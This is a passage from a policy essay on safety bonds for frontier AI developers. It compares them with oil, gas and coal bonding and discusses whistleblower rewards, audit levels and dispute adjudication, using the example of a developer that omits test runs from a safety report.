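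One of Boyd's examples resembles the AI case more closely than a polluted site does. The owners of some Californian petrol stations incurred hundreds of millions of dollars in fines for breaking operating standards, then went bankrupt. Most of the fines had no priority over other debts. Boyd points out that financial assurance can also strengthen monitoring and reporting rules, because it makes the fines for breaking them collectable. The reporting promise in the example would use a bond for much the same purpose.

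### What changed when Texas drillers had to post bonds?

Texas provides the best measurement of what a bond does. In 2001 the state passed a law that extended a partial bonding requirement to every oil and gas operator. From March 2002, each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this timing to compare the output of operators that had posted bonds with that of operators that did not yet have to. It also compared the industry before and after the change.

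The bond requirement drove many small operators out of business, while large operators left at barely above the usual rate. The operators that left also abandoned fewer *orphan wells*, which are unplugged wells with no solvent operator to deal with them. These findings come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

| Outcome | Before the requirement | After it took effect |
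|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of operators leaving the industry in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells per lease among departing operators | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Orphan wells left by departing operators each month | About 16 | About 3 |

The exit figures compare the year before the requirement with the year it took effect. The jump was temporary, and from the next year on, fewer operators left than before the law.

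Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from wells, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because it comes from comparing the whole state before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 per cent. He also found that the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the improvement.

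The bond requirement reduced production only modestly. Output fell by about 5 per cent among the smallest 80 per cent of operators, and most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. This partly answers the objection about liquidity. The requirement may well have driven out some careful operators who were short of cash, but it also removed many of the companies the state had most reason to worry about.

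The smallest bond, $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells, was roughly a year's revenue or more for a fifth of Texas operators, who had annual revenue of less than about $27,000. For a driller with annual revenue of $100 million, the top bond of $250,000 was only 0.25 per cent of that revenue. Large drillers' violations did not noticeably change.

Most frontier developers are more like those large drillers. The Texas results are therefore strong evidence that bonds work on companies that could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy, but weak evidence that they would change a rich AI developer's behaviour. They don't rule this out, because the largest drillers had so little at stake and probably less room to improve. A $1 billion bond would be 5% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, twenty times the share that the $100 million driller had to post.

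### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The federal coal-mining law of 1977 lets regulators accept a company's own guarantee, known as a *self-bond*, if the company passes certain financial tests. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal producers, relied on self-bonds in Wyoming. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch in January 2016 and Peabody in April 2016.

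In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to find other security. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The state then accepted a priority claim of $61 million in place of $411 million in self-bonds. It later made a similar agreement with Arch, for $75 million in place of $486 million. In both cases, the priority claim covered only about 15 per cent of the self-bonded amount.

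The public mostly avoided paying for cleanup, because the companies or the buyers of their mines replaced most of the self-bonds with outside security as the bankruptcies ended. But the states had depended on the restructurings succeeding. In 2018, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding for coal.

An AI bond could easily have the same flaw. If a developer were allowed to guarantee itself until its credit rating fell, it would have to find cash or a surety just when neither was available. A rich developer can get outside security cheaply at the start, so there is little reason to accept its own promise instead.

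### Amounts that nobody raised

The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to oil and gas companies, set its minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state at $25,000 in 1951. In 1960 it set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000. It left both figures unchanged for more than sixty years, while prices rose and companies drilled deeper wells that cost more to plug. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that a 2019 GAO audit found an average bond of $2,122 per well, while the bureau estimates the average cleanup cost at $71,000.

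An operator with no other assets to lose could therefore save $71,000 by abandoning an average well and forfeit only $2,122 of bond money. Even if the bureau was certain to notice, the bond would have to be more than thirty times as large to make this unprofitable. The bureau could demand more than the minimum bond, but it set 82 per cent of bonds at exactly that amount. An operator with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 bond as one with ten.

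State bonds have also been too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of 13 states were smaller than the average cost of plugging an orphan well. In Texas, operators of 100 or more wells post $250,000, which is at most $2,500 per well. Plugging one costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. In April 2026, Inside Climate News reported that Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. This backlog is consistent with Boomhower's findings on the 2001 law. The law forced out many of the weakest operators at the start, but its bonds were never large enough to pay for plugging the wells of companies that failed later.

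In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates that cleaning up the wells under the median statewide bond would cost $497,000, which the new minimum would just cover. The average cost per statewide bond is $4.7 million, because a few bonds cover a very large number of wells. The new minimum would leave the largest cleanup costs mostly uncovered unless the bureau asked for more.

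The increase may not last long enough to apply to many existing bonds. Operators had until June 2026 to bring their old statewide bonds up to the new level, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year. Then, on 24 June, the bureau published *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), in which it proposed going back to $25,000 and $10,000. It argued that large bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, which conflicts with the administration's energy policy. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, noted that the bureau had acknowledged small operators' concerns about the higher amounts. The comment period closed on 24 August, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule.

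In its proposal, the bureau concedes that auditors had repeatedly warned that low minimums gave companies too little incentive to clean up. It says it can still raise individual bonds and now reviews them more strictly, with standard risk scores and deadlines for corrective action. That could help, but the bureau left 82 per cent of bonds at the minimum, which gives little reason for confidence. Taxpayers for Common Sense puts the public's exposure under the old amounts at $6.2 billion. That figure assumes that every operator abandons every producing well, so it is an upper limit on the shortfall at average costs, and the actual bill would probably be much smaller.

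Regulators have erred mainly by asking for too little, although Shogren and colleagues had reason to worry about regulators who take too much. Officials who oversee AI bonds will probably also face pressure to ask for too little. A state that wants to keep its AI companies might accept a smaller bond at each renewal, or waive a forfeiture that a developer says would lead to layoffs. Linking the bond to revenue would make it grow with the company, but officials could still grant waivers. The contract could require an independent trustee's consent before anyone reduced the bond or gave up a claim.

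### When does the company get its money back?

Regulators return coal bonds in stages. A company can recover up to 60 per cent of its bond once it has filled and regraded the land, and more once plants have taken hold. It gets the rest only after it has stayed responsible for the land for at least five years from the last planting, or ten in dry regions. Regulators therefore still hold money for repairs if the plants die or the slope gives way during that time.

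Slow release of the bond also ties up the company's capital, and if little coal is left, the company may prefer never to start the expensive work of restoring the land. *Zombie mines* are mines that a company neither operates nor restores. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, an article in the California Law Review, reports dozens of them in Kentucky and describes a "legal arms race" in which companies try to dodge, delay or abandon their obligations. Oil companies can also delay by leaving wells inactive for years before plugging them. Texas had more than 159,000 inactive wells in April, according to Inside Climate News.

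Owners can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold to low-revenue companies. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar unsold wells, so the buyers were not making up for their weaker finances by running the wells better. The new owners were also less likely to plug them.

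The $1 billion bond avoids open-ended delay because most of its promises fall due when the developer releases a model. But it might end too soon. If the developer published a false report in the 23rd month, an employee would have only a month to file a claim before the developer got its money back. The developer could keep $200 million posted for another two years to cover breaches discovered late. At a premium of 2 per cent a year, that would cost $8 million, which seems reasonable.

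### Is a false report like an unrestored mine?

An unrestored mine remains visible for decades, so an inspector can compare it with what the company promised and ask a contractor what the remaining work would cost. The estimate may be rough. In *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, Raimi and Cilento (2026) found that costs in six states ranged from $1,000 at the cheapest sites to more than $1 million at nine others. But a regulator can check the causes of much of that variation beforehand. Ho recommends adjusting bonds for a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater.

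The four missing test runs in the example leave no such trace. The published report looks the same whether the developer ran ten tests or fourteen, and the model works equally well for customers. The main uncertainty is therefore whether anyone will discover that the report is false, rather than whether the company can pay, as it is with a mine.

A false safety claim also leaves no cleanup bill from which to calculate the forfeiture. The nearest equivalent would be the cost of hiring an outside evaluator to repeat the tests and publish the results. If that cost were $5 million, a bond calculated like a mine's would be $5 million, which would barely deter a developer that stood to gain $400 million by hiding the runs. The bond has to be based on an estimate of the developer's gain, which is much harder to check than a contractor's quote.

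Regulators do not usually base environmental bonds on the harm to the public either. Raimi and Cilento estimate that the cleanups they studied cost about $145 million in total and produced $30 million to $40 million in benefits, mostly from higher property values. They warn that their data are very limited, but the result shows that the cost of fulfilling an obligation can be very different from the harm avoided. A mining bond can be the right size for restoring the land even if nobody knows the dollar value of the damage.

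A mining bond is also useful even when it fails to deter the company, because the state can spend the money on restoring the land. Spending $200 million would not undo a false safety report that customers and regulators had already relied on. Correcting the report would cost far less, and there would be no specific repair to spend most of the forfeited money on. The case for a safety bond therefore depends much more on deterrence and on the chance of catching a breach.

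The access promise and some safeguards fit the environmental model fairly well, because an outsider can check them much as an inspector counts unplugged wells. The reporting promise is closer to farm runoff, where the regulator has no measurements at the source. A trustee's log would record test runs at the source, but it would miss any that the developer kept off the logged system.

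## Who would discover a breach, and would rewards help?

To expose the four missing test runs in the example, someone must have seen them or have the right to look for them. That could be an employee, an auditor the developer hires or, less often, an outside researcher who studies the model after its release.

### What can each of them see?

| Promise | Employees | Hired auditors | Outside researchers |
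|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testing staff know which evaluations they ran | Can compare the bond's list with the test logs | Can check only whether a published report mentions each evaluation |
| Reporting | Anyone who saw the original results can spot an omission | Can find an omission if the logs are complete | Can rerun a test, but only on the released model |
| Access | Staff who arranged the access know the dates | An evaluator can count its own days | Rely on the evaluator to speak up |
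| Safeguards | Engineers know what they switched on | Can test the model with safeguards on and off | Can probe the public product but not models in internal use |
| Incidents | Staff who found the incident know when they found it | Can read the incident log | May notice if the incident affected someone outside |

Outside researchers can sometimes catch a developer contradicting itself. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, came from comparing OpenAI's published documents. A false test result is harder for them to catch. Suppose a researcher runs the biological evaluation ten times on the released model, and it crosses the danger threshold three times. If the true chance of crossing is 4 in 14 per run, ten honest runs would all stay under the threshold only about 3 per cent of the time, so the developer's clean record looks suspicious. But the developer can reply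 that the researcher used better prompts, or that the model changed between tests, and either could be true. The researcher has good reason to ask for the logs but has not proved a breach.

### How hard can an auditor look?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level requires more access than the one below. The table's third column applies the paper's descriptions of these levels to the four missing runs. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

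| Level | What the auditor gets | Would the audit find the missing runs? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of testing the model from outside, with limited internal documents | Unlikely, since the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, with samples of test logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Possibly, if the runs are in the logs and the auditor checks that test | About $1 million or more |
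| 3 | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine any system or decision | Probably, unless the developer concealed them very skilfully | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Almost certainly | Several million dollars a year |

A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and can catch a developer that reports only its favourable results, provided the sample includes the right evaluations. If the developer ran 50 evaluations and the auditor had time to check ten against their logs, a random sample would include the biological test only a fifth of the time. A sensible auditor would start with the most dangerous subjects, but that would not help if the developer had kept the four runs off the logged system. Brundage and colleagues accept that the two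 lower levels are better at finding mistakes than deliberate deception.

In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. Level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but both would require heavy investment. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

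If a better audit raised the chance of proving a breach from 0.25 to 0.4, the forfeiture needed would fall by $600 million on the earlier figures. At a premium of 2 per cent, the developer would save $12 million a year, which is probably more than a level 3 audit would cost.

But the developer normally pays the auditor, and an auditor who finds embarrassing problems may not be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would have someone else pay at level 3. They would add bounties at level 4 for whistleblowers who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing, so even their most intrusive audit relies partly on insiders.

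### Who has exposed fraud in the past?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, 7 per cent. The auditors' share was rather low given that they had legal access to the books and were paid to examine them.

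Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where they could earn a reward. In health care, where the government is often the victim and the law pays people who expose such frauds, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Reporting also often harmed employees. Of those who were named, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

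These figures leave out frauds that nobody discovers. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same economists, estimates how many there are by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. New auditors and suspicious investors examined those companies unusually closely and uncovered more old frauds. Comparing them with other companies suggested that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. That is within the 0.25 to 0.4 range assumed for the bond, although accounting fraud leaves a paper trail that a safety test may not.

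In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information), and between 43 and 57 per cent damaged their careers.

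Money was a motive in only 27 per cent of the cases, while at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. The sample limits how much these figures count against rewards, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. It also includes only people who came forward and became well known, so it leaves out the people a reward is meant to persuade, who kept quiet because the risk was too great.

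Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported it outside. Among cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. That is longer than the full term of the bond in the example, which strengthens the case for keeping part of the money posted after the term ends.

### How do existing rewards work?

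The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers get more for providing important information, helping investigators and using the company's internal reporting system, and less for delaying unreasonably or taking part in the misconduct. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent.

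The SEC's annual whistleblower award totals vary widely. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives $600 million for fiscal year 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. A few very large cases can account for most of a year's total.

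Most tips don't lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and paid 48 people that year, although two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. One whistleblower that year identified witnesses and documents for an investigation and saved the staff considerable time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender. A safety bond would avoid that problem because the money would be set aside before the case began.

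The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, runs a similar programme with the same percentages and $1 million threshold. Its payments are just as uneven. It approved $42 million in fiscal year 2024 but only $4.6 million in 2025, despite receiving almost as many tips, according to *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* (Whistleblower Network News). In September 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reported 15 awards worth over $158 million. Two months later, the agency divided more than $11 million among 14 people, according to *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (Claims Journal, 2026).

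The older American model is *qui tam*, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can file a lawsuit that stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The person usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the department joins the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. In fiscal year 2025, the department reported a record of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act, and private parties filed nearly 1,300 new *qui tam* suits. Defendants have challenged the procedure as unconstitutional.

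An employee with proof of a false safety report could try one of these routes if the report had misled investors or helped win a federal contract. Even if California added rewards to SB 53 on the SEC's terms, a single maximum fine of $1 million would not exceed the threshold for a reward, and 30 per cent of it would be only $300,000. Under the bond, a reward of 10 per cent of the $200 million forfeiture would be $20 million.

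### Do rewards prevent fraud?

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) tested whether paying whistleblowers reduces fraud as well as increasing reports of it. They studied the 2010 law that created the SEC's reward programme. Employees of some companies could already earn rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned shares in those companies, so the federal programme changed less for them. Comparing these companies with others before and after the law, Berger and Lee estimated that it cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at companies the state laws didn't already cover.

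In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied *qui tam* suits over Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the treatments at issue with spending on similar treatments. After suits that recovered about $1.9 billion in settlements, Medicare saved nearly $19 billion over five years, as other providers also stopped making the same false claims. He chose successful suits, so the average suit probably saves less.

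Judging by these studies, rewards would probably deter some false safety reports, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict. Medicare pays millions of bills, in which investigators can look for patterns, while a frontier developer may publish only a few system cards a year.

Rewards might discourage people who would have reported a breach for moral reasons. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards generally increased reporting, though the evidence was mixed on whether they weakened moral motives. On balance, Beri and Baker favour rewards. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the sanctions than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are very large, because an AI researcher may give up an unusually lucrative career by reporting.

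### What protects an AI employee who reports?

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the promise did not stop other companies from proposing similar contracts. Even an unenforceable agreement can frighten someone who cannot afford a lawsuit.

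California has since closed part of that gap. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

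These protections might not cover a claimant under a bond. The protected recipients in SB 53 do not include a private adjudicator or trustee, so an employee who took the logs straight to the adjudicator might have less protection than one who took them to the Attorney General. Some breaches of the bond may also be legal. Giving an evaluator ten days of access instead of the promised twenty breaks the bond, but it breaks the law only if the developer's own framework or public statements also promised twenty. The bond should therefore include the developer's promise not to retaliate against anyone who files an honest claim, and a release from any confidentiality agreement that would stop the employee from giving evidence to the adjudicator. The employee would still be wise to report to the Attorney General at the same time.

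A bipartisan group of senators introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report AI-related lawbreaking, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. It would also make any contract that waived these rights unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold note that it covers reports to the government or within the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double back pay and damages, but the bill as introduced offers no reward for reporting a problem. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

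Anonymity would be harder to provide than legal protection. According to CFTC text published by Mondo Visione, the agency conceals the exact amount of an award and which enforcement action led to it, so that nobody can work out who the whistleblower was. A bond's adjudicator could withhold the whistleblower's name, but a ruling about four runs of one biological test would still narrow the possible sources to the few people who had seen them.

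### Would one employee in a hundred be enough?

Suppose 100 employees know about the missing runs and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting them. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one reports is about 63 per cent. If each person's chance rose to 3 per cent, perhaps because of a reward, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent.

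| Employees who know | 1% chance each | 3% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | More than 99% |

A frontier developer has thousands of employees, but only those who know about a breach can report it. If only five people saw the test runs, the chance that at least one would report a breach is just 14 per cent, even if each had an independent 3 per cent chance of doing so. A bond might make this worse by encouraging the developer to restrict who sees test results, which would also be bad for safety. The bond's terms could counter this by requiring the test software to send each result automatically to, say, twenty employees in different teams.

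The calculation also wrongly assumes that each employee decides independently. Employees work in the same place, hear the same arguments from management and own shares in the same company. If a scandal cut the share price by a tenth, one employee's report would cost a colleague with $10 million in shares $1 million. Beri and Baker found that social pressure had discouraged at least 47 per cent of the whistleblowers in their sample, all of whom came forward anyway.

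Suppose that four times out of five the staff trust their leaders, and each of the 100 has only a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting. The rest of the time that trust has broken down, and each has a 14 per cent chance. The average is still 3 per cent. But the chance that anyone reports is about 22 per cent when staff trust their leaders and almost 100 per cent when they don't. The overall chance is therefore 38 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent given by the simple formula. Adding more employees who trust their leaders would help much less than that formula implies.

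A large reward could weaken this solidarity. Suppose an employee would give up $10 million in unvested shares and $5 million in future pay by reporting. If the claim has a four in five chance of succeeding, the reward has to be nearly $19 million for its expected value to cover that loss. The $300,000 from a California fine would be too small to matter to this person, but $30 million from the bond might be enough. If most of the reward went to the first person to report, each employee considering it would also have to worry that a colleague was about to file.

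### Hanson's bounty hunters

Robin Hanson would make such competition the basis of law enforcement in general. In his system of *fine-insured bounties*, set out in the blog post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the government decides what is a crime, sets a fine for it and runs the courts. It leaves detection to private bounty hunters, who collect the fine if they prove that someone committed a crime. Many offenders could not afford the fine, so everyone must have an insurer that will pay it. The insurer has a financial reason to keep its clients from committing crimes, and might offer a lower premium to a client who agrees to monitoring or to harsher punishment if caught.

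Some people have suggested using this system to stop AI development altogether. If building advanced AI carried a large fine, each person added to a secret project could turn in the others. An insurer could also act on suspicion, long before anyone had enough evidence to go to court, for instance by charging more to a client who bought large numbers of AI chips.

A safety bond uses the same kind of bounty, but applies it to a company that has broken its own promise and leaves AI development legal. The developer also ultimately pays, because the surety bills it for any payout, whereas Hanson's insurer bears the fine and controls its client through premiums and conditions. The surety for a rich developer therefore has much less reason to monitor its client than Hanson's insurer would. Others have to do more of the monitoring, which is a further argument for good audits and a substantial reward.

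Paying the whole fine to the bounty hunter, as Hanson proposes, would probably be excessive here. An employee who would report a breach for $30 million does not need $200 million, and the larger prize would attract many more weak or dishonest claims.

### Why bug bounties do not fill the gap

AI developers already pay outsiders to find problems. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. These programmes help find weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, and a successful jailbreak might count as evidence under the safeguards promise.

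The fault in the case of the four missing runs is in what the company told the public, not in the model, which may have behaved exactly as the tests recorded. A researcher who enters a jailbreak contest gets access to a product but not to the company's logs. The developer writes the contest rules, chooses who may enter and decides who wins. OpenAI required participants in its biology contest to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could stop them from using what they found in a claim against the company. A developer has little reason to pay someone to prove that its own report was false, though it has good reason to pay $25,000 to learn about a weakness it can repair quietly.

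Bug bounties could still lead to claims if the bond's terms let researchers tell the adjudicator that a promised safeguard was missing, despite the contest's confidentiality rules. Researchers would first give the developer a short time to fix anything attackers could exploit. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research that follows established practices. Without one, a researcher who tests a model in ways the terms of service forbid may risk a lawsuit.

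### Who should get the $200 million?

When the employee proves that the developer left out the four runs, the adjudicator could divide the forfeiture as follows.

| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 15% | $30 million |
| Costs of the case and of correcting the report | 5% | $10 million |
| Independent fund for outside testing and audits | 80% | $160 million |

The claimant's share is towards the low end of the SEC's range because the forfeiture is so large. A fixed percentage would work badly for other breaches. An employee who exposed a late incident report would receive only $1.5 million from the $10 million forfeiture, so the bond could pay 30 per cent on small sums, as the SEC usually does. Fifteen per cent of the full $1 billion would be $150 million, far more than it would take to persuade most people to report a breach. Paying 15 per cent of the first $200 million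 and 5 per cent of anything above it would reduce that to $70 million.

If several employees contributed, the adjudicator could divide the reward as the SEC does, according to how important each person's information was and how early it arrived. Auditors should not normally qualify, because they are already paid to look. An employee who helped hide the runs might get a reduced share instead of nothing, since people who took part often have the best evidence. The SEC reduced four awards for such involvement in fiscal year 2025.

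The correction period may discourage employees from raising errors internally. The developer forfeits nothing if it corrects its report before anyone files a claim, so an employee who goes to a manager first, rather than straight to the adjudicator, may lose the chance of $30 million. The developer could agree in advance to pay a fixed sum, perhaps $1 million, to anyone who prompts a material correction by raising an error internally. This would be less than the reward for a successful claim, but the employee would run much less risk.

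About half of the $10 million for costs could pay an outside evaluator to repeat the biological tests and publish the results. The other half would cover the adjudicator and the claimant's reasonable legal fees, and anything left over would go to the fund. Few employees could afford to fight a frontier developer's lawyers on their own, so the bond should advance some of the claimant's fees if the claim passes an initial review.

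A fund for outside testing seems a better use of the remaining $160 million than giving it to the adjudicator or to an agency that would come to depend on forfeitures for its budget, neither of which should receive it. If a level 3 audit costs $5 million a year, the money could pay for audits of six developers for five years, with $10 million to spare. The fund would also let someone other than the developer pay the auditors. But the auditors would then have an interest in future forfeitures, so the fund's trustees should set audit fees in advance and pay the same amount whether or not the auditors find a breach.

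## Who should decide whether a promise was broken?

Before any of the $200 million is paid out, someone has to decide whether the developer left four test runs out of its report, as the employee claims. The bond's terms could give that decision to a court, a regulator, private arbitrators, a standing board of experts, or software that applies a fixed rule.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy | Finality |
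|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Often two years or more | A generalist judge who hears expert witnesses | Strong | Mostly public, though a judge can seal evidence | Final after appeals |
| Regulator | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Depends on its staff | Needs no money from the developer but faces political pressure | Can keep evidence confidential | Courts can review the decision |
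| Arbitral tribunal | Often one to two years, about six months under fast-track rules | The parties can choose specialists | Depends on who appoints it | Private | Courts rarely overturn an award |
| Standing expert board | One to three months | Members already know the bond and the tests | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Private | Binding at first, but open to a fresh hearing |
| Automatic rule | Minutes | Only what its programmers foresaw | Strong once it is running | Needs only the data it compares | Immediate and hard to reverse |

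A court is the best place to find out what executives knew, because it can force witnesses to testify. Arbitrators have less power to do this, and an expert board has none. But a two-year bond could expire before the trial began, and the developer would contest every document about biological weapons that might enter the public record.

A regulator can move much faster when the law lets it act first and justify itself later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and that the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to defend the order. This procedure suits an emergency better than a dispute over a report. No agency is responsible for deciding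 whether an evaluator got the twenty days it was promised.

The best arrangement is probably an expert board that decides quickly, with arbitrators to hear appeals. The construction industry has handled disputes in a similar way for decades.

### Pay now, argue later

In 1996 the British Parliament gave the parties to most construction contracts a right to take any dispute to an adjudicator at any time. Builders had been going bankrupt while they waited for courts to decide who owed them money. The adjudicator, often a surveyor or a lawyer, has 28 days to decide. The party that brought the dispute can agree to 14 more, and both sides must agree to any longer extension. The loser must comply at once but can still have a court or arbitrator decide the dispute afresh.

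Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, surveyed ten bodies that appoint adjudicators and 166 people who work on these cases. The bodies received 2,264 disputes in the year to April 2024, the most on record. Only 16 per cent of respondents said a typical case finished within 28 days. Another 48 per cent said it took 29 to 42 days, and about a third said it took longer. A safety bond should therefore allow about six weeks for a decision.

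Few losing parties seem to challenge an adjudicator's decision. Fifty-two per cent of respondents said that none of the past year's adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration, and another 18 per cent said that fewer than 5 per cent had. However, most respondents had handled no more than five cases that year, so many of them could have missed a later challenge by chance.

Some losers refuse to pay, and the winner then has to ask a court to enforce the decision. In 219 such cases with published judgments since October 2011, the specialist court enforced 77 per cent of decisions in full. It usually rejected the others because the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or had treated one side unfairly. These figures don't measure how often adjudicators are right, because English courts enforce wrong decisions too. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator miscalculated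 and ordered Bouygues to pay about £208,000 when it should have received money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was binding because the adjudicator had answered the right question, even if wrongly. But it suspended the payment because Dahl-Jensen was insolvent and might never have repaid it.

The sums are also far smaller than in the example. Claims were most commonly worth between £125,000 and £500,000, and no respondent described claims above £50 million as typical. Nazzini and Godhe infer from fees that adjudicators usually spend 34 to 47 hours on a case. A company may accept an imperfect decision based on a week's work when £300,000 is at stake, because continuing the dispute could cost more than it would recover. But a developer that had lost $200 million would almost certainly appeal.

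The precedent is closer in the kind of question adjudicators answer. The most common claims, which 63 per cent of respondents named, are nicknamed "smash and grab". In these, a contractor demands the full amount of an invoice because the customer missed the deadline for disputing it. The adjudicator checks dates and notices, and leaves the value of the work to be decided later. A panel that compares a published report with a test log would do much the same.

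### Boards that are there from the start

The parties to large international construction projects often set up a *dispute board* before anything has gone wrong. It usually has three members, who visit the site and read progress reports, so they already know the project when a dispute arises. The first board served in 1975, during work on the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, and in 1995 the World Bank began requiring boards for contracts above $50 million that it financed. Under the widely used contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the board has 84 days to decide. Its decision becomes final unless one side objects within 28 days.

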